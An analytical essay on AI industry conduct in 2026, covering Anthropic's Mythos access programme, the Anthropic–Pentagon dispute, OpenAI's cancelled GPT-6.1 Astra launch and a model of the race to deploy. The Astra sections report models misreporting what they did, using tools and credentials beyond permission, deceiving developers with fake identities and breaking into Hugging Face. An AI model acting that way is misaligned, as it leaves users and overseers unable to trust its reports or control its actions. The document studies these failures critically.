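At least five of the eleven launch partners had other business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its investors and suppliers, while Broadcom and Nvidia design chips that it uses. The membership list is still weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a list based only on security would include most of the same names. These companies make the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that other organisations depend on. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit, and many of the later members run water or power systems.

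The credits are better evidence of a commercial motive. They work like a free sample, because a company that spends months building its security checks around Mythos is likely to keep paying when the credits run out. The checks are still just as useful, but Anthropic can expect to recover some of the $100 million, so the offer is a weaker costly signal than its size suggests.

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Axios argues that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

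Security companies have the most to lose from a refusal. Escape, which sells automated test attacks, describes the work that Anthropic's programme allows as its "whole platform". ArmorCode, another security company, publicised its acceptance in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Approval can be quick for an individual, and one researcher, writing for AppSec Santa, was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. But Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand, and a company that is waiting may lose customers to a competitor that already has access.

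Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic must separately approve each service that the organisation sells to clients, and it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

These rules have a good safety reason, since a criminal could otherwise get the less restricted model by becoming a security company's customer. But Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which probably competes with some of the companies Anthropic is judging. A refusal could protect the public, Anthropic's sales or both, and the applicant would struggle to tell which. OpenAI has the same power over companies that build on GPT-5.5-Cyber.

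### What outsiders would need to know

Admissions figures would be the most useful disclosure. Each lab could publish how many organisations applied, how many it refused and how long applicants waited, separating existing customers from everyone else. If small hospitals and water companies wait months while large customers get in within days, commercial interests are probably influencing the decisions. An outside body could hear appeals, particularly from companies that compete with the lab. Anthropic suggested at launch that an independent organisation might eventually take over this kind of work.

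Repair figures should track the same group of flaws over time. Anthropic's 12% repair rate combines reports from last winter with reports maintainers received days before the count, so a burst of new reports lowers the rate even if nobody is working more slowly. A more informative figure would be how many of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22 had a fix six months later. Partners could publish the same figure for their own software, using their own severity ratings, without revealing where any flaw is.

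The labs could also publish how much each member received in credits and how much it later spent. High spending wouldn't show that a programme had failed, because a company fixing hundreds of serious flaws has good reason to pay for the tool that finds them. It would be more worrying if spending rose but repairs didn't.

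## The Pentagon contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was helping government agencies use its Mythos model to secure their software while suing the Department of Defense. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day President Trump banned Anthropic, and said its contract protected the same limits.

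### The contract and the refusal

Much of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes both sides' emails and memos. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon accepted those terms and gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

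In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions so that Claude could be put on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

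Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

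Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute and also sell to the military.

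### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon sent Anthropic its formal notices on March 4 under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, and did so on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
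| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and both bans | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won on most claims | September 25: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The email casts doubt on whether he believed Anthropic might sabotage the military.

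The government's technical argument also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

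The D.C. Circuit accepted that second argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", so it will always depend on how Anthropic trains its next model. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, and found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

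The different wording of the two laws explains only part of this disagreement, because the courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't explain a ban on business unrelated to the military. The government conceded in San Francisco that no law allowed that ban. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore strongest for the broadest measures and weaker for the Pentagon's choice of supplier.

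On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as open in November. In the San Francisco case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

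At the start of December, Anthropic still could not do Pentagon work but could sell to civilian agencies. MeriTalk had described the same division in April, after the two early rulings, adding that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

### What each contract forbids

OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and added stronger language on surveillance two days later. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on automated decisions.

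| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data |
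| Automated decisions | Not one of its two limits | AI may not make high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wrote the terms and offered to consider exceptions | The Pentagon applies existing law and its own policy, and OpenAI can object |
| What enforces it | The contract | The contract, cloud-only use, OpenAI's filters and its security-cleared staff |

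Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would apply regardless of the law, while OpenAI's applies only where another rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules itself. OpenAI says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published clause only partly supports this, because it dates the 2023 directive it cites on testing autonomous systems but not the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

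OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, while such a weapon would need a model on board. This is a real obstacle for a drone that may lose its connection. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network, so the contract's wording still matters.

The surveillance clause that OpenAI added in March is in some ways broader than Anthropic's limit. It covers the tracking of a single American as well as mass surveillance, and it covers data that the government buys, such as location records from phone apps. But it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which leaves out the accidental collection that worried Anthropic. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could read the clause as banning only what is already illegal. The Pentagon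 has also given an assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That is probably the better protection, because those agencies are the most likely to carry out mass surveillance.

Anthropic's contract had stricter wording than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had almost no way to enforce it. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude or block a forbidden request, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply. OpenAI runs and updates filters on the requests its models receive, has engineers on the project, and can end the contract if the government violates its terms. The filters would probably catch a crude request to track a named American. They would be less useful when an analyst uploads a million location records without saying whose they are.

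These controls are awkward for the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would alter or disable its software, yet it gave OpenAI more power to do so. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon had less reason to expect a dispute. On March 2, the day OpenAI announced its new clause, Michael wrote that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because it insisted on limits beyond those in the law. That clause also seems to go beyond the law, since American agencies can often buy personal data legally.

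Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He was describing the deal before OpenAI revised it in March. Anthropic may not have had the chance to accept the revised version before Trump and Hegseth announced their bans.

### Who should decide what the military may do

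The government argues that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. A company that makes missiles doesn't approve their targets. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. He argues that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

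Michael gave two examples of how such a veto might work. He said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Waiting for an answer could be disastrous during a missile attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government didn't identify any attempt to stop it.

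This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for the designation. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The Pentagon made the designation because Claude could still reach its systems inside contractors' products, but a rule against using Claude in Pentagon work would have prevented that without calling Anthropic a security risk.

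Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, pointed out that under the ruling, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Losing one contract does a large lab little harm, but the label can scare away customers who never deal with the military. If the ruling stands, every lab that sells to the Pentagon has a strong commercial reason not to insist on its own limits.

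### Predicted and actual losses

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It predicted that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, and the injunction blocked the broadest measures after four weeks, so the predictions were never fully tested.

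The losses in the court record are much smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about their association with it, though this doesn't show that they cancelled orders. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut off Claude within days, until the court's injunction barred them from enforcing the ban.

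It is unclear whether even the Pentagon's own contracts have ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled them in March, but government lawyers later argued in San Francisco that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't yet been terminated. Anthropic could lose at most $200 million over two years from the July 2025 agreement, or an average of $100 million a year. That was about 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and 0.15% of its sales at the third-quarter rate.

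Anthropic kept growing quickly that spring, and the government cited reports from April and June as proof that the designation hadn't hurt the company's reputation. Lin gave these reports little weight, because by then the injunction was protecting Anthropic. The growth is also poor evidence that the refusal attracted customers, since much of it came from Claude Code.

Some of the damage to Anthropic may come later. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them entirely goes further than the law requires, but a contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the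 company's prospectus also mentions customers who might delay or forgo purchases.

### Anthropic's refusal as a signal

If Anthropic had stood to lose only the contract, its refusal would have cost it little. About 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would have replaced the contract's $100 million in a year. The court's order contains no sign-up figures, but a well-known company could plausibly attract that many people by defying an unpopular demand.

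Anthropic knew it was risking much more than the contract, because Hegseth had told the company on February 24 that he would cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. If Anthropic thought there was a one-in-four chance of losing $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, the expected loss from that threat was $500 million. Adding $100 million for the contract brings the total to $600 million. Anthropic would then have needed 2.5 million new subscribers to break even, and it couldn't have counted on getting them. It may have expected a court to intervene, which would reduce the expected loss, but suing the government is expensive and the outcome is uncertain.

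Amodei's private emails gave the same reasons for the limits as his public statement. He was making these arguments by early December, before the press had covered the dispute, when there was little publicity to gain. The comparison with OpenAI and xAI also favours Anthropic, since both accepted the same customer's terms. But neither had received the same ultimatum, and giving in could have hurt Anthropic too, because it had built its reputation on caution more than either rival had.

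The refusal probably helped Anthropic recruit and keep staff, though nobody has published figures on how many people joined or stayed because of it. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so some of the people it would most like to hire admired the refusal. Amodei may well have expected this benefit, and a company whose researchers care about such limits has a commercial reason to maintain the limits. That makes the refusal less of a sacrifice, but only a company that had recruited such researchers would have had this reason.

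The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic valued these two limits, and better evidence of its values than its promise to keep ads out of Claude. It doesn't show a general reluctance to work with the military, since Anthropic had already dropped most of its other restrictions and was still exchanging draft contracts with Michael in March.

### OpenAI's acceptance

OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to reduce the tension between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and said publicly that Anthropic shouldn't be designated. Defending a rival fits the aim of reducing tension, but OpenAI gave up little by doing so and could one day face the same treatment.

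The timing suggests a commercial motive as well. OpenAI signed just as its main competitor was losing the customer, and the deal made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude. But Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and xAI had signed earlier, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have changed the outcome just by refusing. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the contract's value. If it were also worth $100 million a year, it would be about 0.3% of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. Access to a large customer and goodwill in Washington were probably worth more to OpenAI than that revenue.

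In a February 27 staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. The phrase is an unfair description of OpenAI's technical controls, which were stronger than Anthropic's, but a fairer one of the first version of the contract, which mostly restated existing law.

On February 28, OpenAI said it was confident that the Pentagon couldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. By March 2, it had obtained an explicit ban on using purchased data for such surveillance, which the published February clauses lacked. The Pentagon agreed to the change within days, so OpenAI could probably have obtained it before signing if it had been willing to wait.

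## GPT-6.1 Astra and the time given to safety testing

On September 28, 2026, seven months after hurriedly signing its Pentagon contract, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on November 17, fifty days after the cancellation. Labs rarely cancel a launch because of poor safety results, and in 2025 critics had accused both OpenAI and Google of moving too fast.

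### What the tests found

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

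Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks the model to repair a billing program, but the model lacks access to the customer database. It uses a password it found in another file, makes the repair, and reports only that the program now works, so the user has no reason to look for the intrusion.

The overreach was closely tied to the model's main selling point. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up will eventually bypass a restriction it should have respected.

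It is hard for outsiders to tell how badly the model failed without seeing its scores and the pass mark. Jain's statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception.

By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI refused to sell a model worse than its current product, but it kept selling that product, GPT-6 Astra, which had serious faults of its own. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the model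 often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but also attacked targets it had described as real. Refusing to sell any model that behaves this way would have been a stricter standard than the one OpenAI applied.

### Who decided

Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thinks OpenAI was right, but objects to a private company making it at all. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. If OpenAI followed this process, managers who also had a revenue target to meet made the final decision.

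The framework probably didn't require the cancellation. Its thresholds mainly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved. Anthropic had similar discretion when it held back Mythos.

OpenAI had less freedom to launch than this suggests, because it had spent the previous six weeks promising caution. That summer, in an internal test of hacking skills, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited that incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest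 planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its compute costs.

On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't adequately safeguard. OpenAI had also required Astra to pass an alignment test before more of its own staff could use it. Launching GPT-6.1 three weeks after Lehane's statement, when the model had done badly on alignment tests, would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI if the results had leaked.

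The Hugging Face break-in also shows that cancelling a launch can't prevent every harm, since the model wasn't on sale and the victim wasn't a customer. Longer testing protects users from a faulty model, but it also keeps the model in use inside the company for longer, where it can still do harm if it is poorly contained. OpenAI had already faced this problem with an earlier model built for long tasks. It paused that model's internal use after several incidents, then created new tests based on the failures.

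### What the delay cost

As with Mythos, sceptics could suspect that the warning was really advertising. The timing lends this some support, since OpenAI made its announcement the day before both its developer conference and a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump. Jackson doubts the explanation because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI must have noticed. An admission that a model lies to its users also seems unlikely to attract business customers.

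A better commercial explanation is that GPT-6.1 was a flawed product. An agent that exceeds its instructions and hides having done so could have driven away OpenAI's customers or exposed the company to lawsuits, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision.

OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed about $12 billion below its internal target that autumn. If GPT-6.1 would have closed the whole gap from October 1, its absence cost OpenAI about $33 million a day, or $1.5 billion by the time GPT-6.2 arrived. The real loss was almost certainly much smaller, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and even GPT-6.2 hadn't lifted revenue by the end of November. The missing launch may be one reason sales were flat in October, but nobody has shown that it was.

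The cancellation also gave rivals an opportunity. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, keeping the price per token unchanged and cutting the cost per task by up to 30%, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (2026). Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, though such promises are easy to make online.

On November 18, the day after GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The post sets out separate precautions for research, for use inside the company and for release to the public. The admission is fairly credible because a company whose sales have stalled is reluctant to tell investors that its products will arrive later, though it also gave OpenAI a respectable excuse for the stall. The slowdown was also relative to a fast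 pace. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two further models, Sol and Luna, in September alone.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. The episode therefore looks more like a delay of several weeks than the loss of a model. It is moderately good evidence that a bad test result can now stop a launch at OpenAI. GPT-6.2's scores on the two measures that GPT-6.1 failed would show whether the company had used the time to fix the faults.

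### David Robinson's criticism

Five days after the cancellation, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also spoke to NPR (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

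Robinson mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models in steps, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wants rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant, where operators can't learn from a meltdown and try again.

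There is a reasonable case for releasing models in steps. Millions of users will find faults that laboratory tests miss, as they did within days when GPT-4o began flattering them, and a small step usually does less damage than a large one. But this case depends on the damage being small enough to repair. It was much stronger when the typical failure was a foolish answer than it is now that a model has broken into another company's systems.

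OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures. That is probably true, but Robinson complained about pace and culture, and a company can keep adding safeguards while leaving its staff too little time to use them. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 answers the complaint better than its official reply does. Robinson could reasonably respond that OpenAI discovered the problem when the model was days or weeks from launch.

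The two sides disagree less about the goal. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring labs to document their safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI takes the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but treats it as something to work towards because AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously.

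### Short tests and late reports in 2025

Earlier models had drawn the same complaint about haste. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers were given only days to examine new models, compared with months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

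OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair answer for known dangers, because a computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight, but a poor one for dangers nobody has identified yet. The GPT-4 tester spent the two months finding out what to look for, and OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in the same month as the Financial Times report.

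Agents make the problem harder. Testing a model that works on its own for two days takes at least two days, and if testers find and correct a fault, testing again takes another two. Ten rounds take almost three weeks, however many chips the lab has.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but published its safety report about three weeks later, even though it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for important new models. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments.

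| Model | Public release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None, because OpenAI didn't consider it a frontier model |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 22, 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 42 days later |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Same day |

Customers had to decide whether to trust Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 before their safety reports came out. In those weeks the labs gained users, and outsiders had no report to criticise. The delays don't prove that the tests were short, since the companies may have been slow to write up the results.

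Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a report no later than the day they release a new frontier model. A repeat of Google's three-week gap would now probably be illegal. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices meet the Californian law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The Californian law doesn't set a minimum length for the tests.

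### The rival-release clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

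The clause makes some sense because, if a rival already sells a model that helps anyone write malware, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away will go there instead. OpenAI would then lose customers by being strict and protect almost nobody. This reasoning fails if the two models are good at different kinds of attack, or if the rival repairs its safeguards after OpenAI has relaxed its own.

If every lab had such a clause and kept to its conditions, none of them could be the first to weaken its safeguards. But a single careless company outside the arrangement could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI would also judge whether the conditions held while it was losing business to the rival in question. The promise to announce any adjustment is therefore the most useful part, since outsiders could at least see when OpenAI had used the clause.

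OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, then began rewriting it in August. In a September post, Lehane cited the framework as requiring the company to slow or stop when safeguards fall short. A firm duty to stop is hard to reconcile with a right to loosen the requirements when a competitor does. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own unilateral commitment to pause.

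### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much safety competitors would choose if the first to build a powerful AI won everything. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

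A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

An example with two labs and invented numbers illustrates the model. Full safety testing takes ten weeks, and each week removes ten percentage points of disaster risk. Lab A's AI model is ready for testing three weeks before lab B's. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 50, so *e* is 0.5. Both labs know all of this.

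If A plans to test for eight weeks, B can release just ahead of it by testing for slightly under five. That gives B about a 50% chance of winning 100, for an expected payoff of about 50. If B lets A win, it has an 80% chance of getting 50, for an expected payoff of 40. B will therefore race to release first. If A plans only six weeks, B would have to cut its testing to three to catch up, and racing and waiting would both have an expected payoff of 30. Six weeks is the longest A can test without giving B a reason to race, and it leaves a 40% risk of disaster.

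In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A would test for only three weeks if the loser got nothing, and the risk would be 70%, but it could complete all ten weeks if the loser got 75.

The next table gives the average risk when *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, calculated from the equilibrium for each state of knowledge.

| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
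|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | *μ* / (*ne*) | 50% | 80% |
| Its own ability | *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)) | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | Leader: lead / *e* | 67% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely because the leader usually has a closer rival. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge can also increase the danger, since a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. Knowing about other teams doesn't always add to the danger, although they write in their summary that it does. With two teams and *e* at 0.5, the risk is zero if neither team knows either's ability, 56% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. Openness is safer than private knowledge in this case because a leader that is far ahead can see that it has time to be careful.

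In this model, a lab also has a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. If a regulator made both labs test for ten weeks, A would still finish three weeks ahead. Its expected gain would rise from 60 to 100, and B's from 30 to 50. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed common safety checks that labs would have to pass before building more capable models. It argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The argument is sound, but a company that cared only about profit could make it too, so the proposal is weaker evidence of OpenAI's values than the pause.

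### When an unsafe product hurts its maker

In the model, a disaster ruins everyone equally, but most failures of commercial AI hurt the company that caused them and help its rivals. Suppose instead that when A's product fails, its customers move to B, which then collects the full 100. This gives B a good reason to let A go first. A can test for almost nine weeks before B is tempted to race, and the risk falls from 40% to about 13%.

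The model also assumes a single race, but labs compete in a new one every few weeks. OpenAI lost its October launch and was back on the market in November, so the loser of a race keeps most of what it had. That corresponds to a low *e*, which allows more testing. On these assumptions, competition should not push a lab to release a model like GPT-6.1, since its faults would have affected paying customers and OpenAI had another chance within weeks.

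But customers can punish only the faults they can see, and they can't easily tell whether a lab tested an agent for three weeks or nine. Lawsuits are also slow. The eight states sued OpenAI about 18 months after the flattering GPT-4o update, and a manager who heavily discounts future money will give little weight to a penalty that distant.

The original assumptions fit better where the harm falls on everyone, including competitors, as it would if a model helped somebody release a dangerous virus. They also fit a race to build self-improving AI, if the first lab to succeed would gain a lead that nobody could close. Lehane writes that such AI doesn't exist yet and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The commercial pressures that probably helped stop GPT-6.1 would do much less to stop that kind of launch.

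### How to find out whether competition shortens testing

There isn't yet enough public data to answer the question. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that frontier labs' safety policies commonly specify when and how often to run tests, such as before release or during training. These commitments don't set how long a test must last, so a lab can meet them with a test that takes an afternoon.

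The available data measure how much labs disclose more than how long they spend on safety testing. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The index also changed its questions and the companies it covered, so only part of the decline reflects a change in behaviour. But the decline suggests that outsiders were learning less about how labs worked as competition grew more intense.

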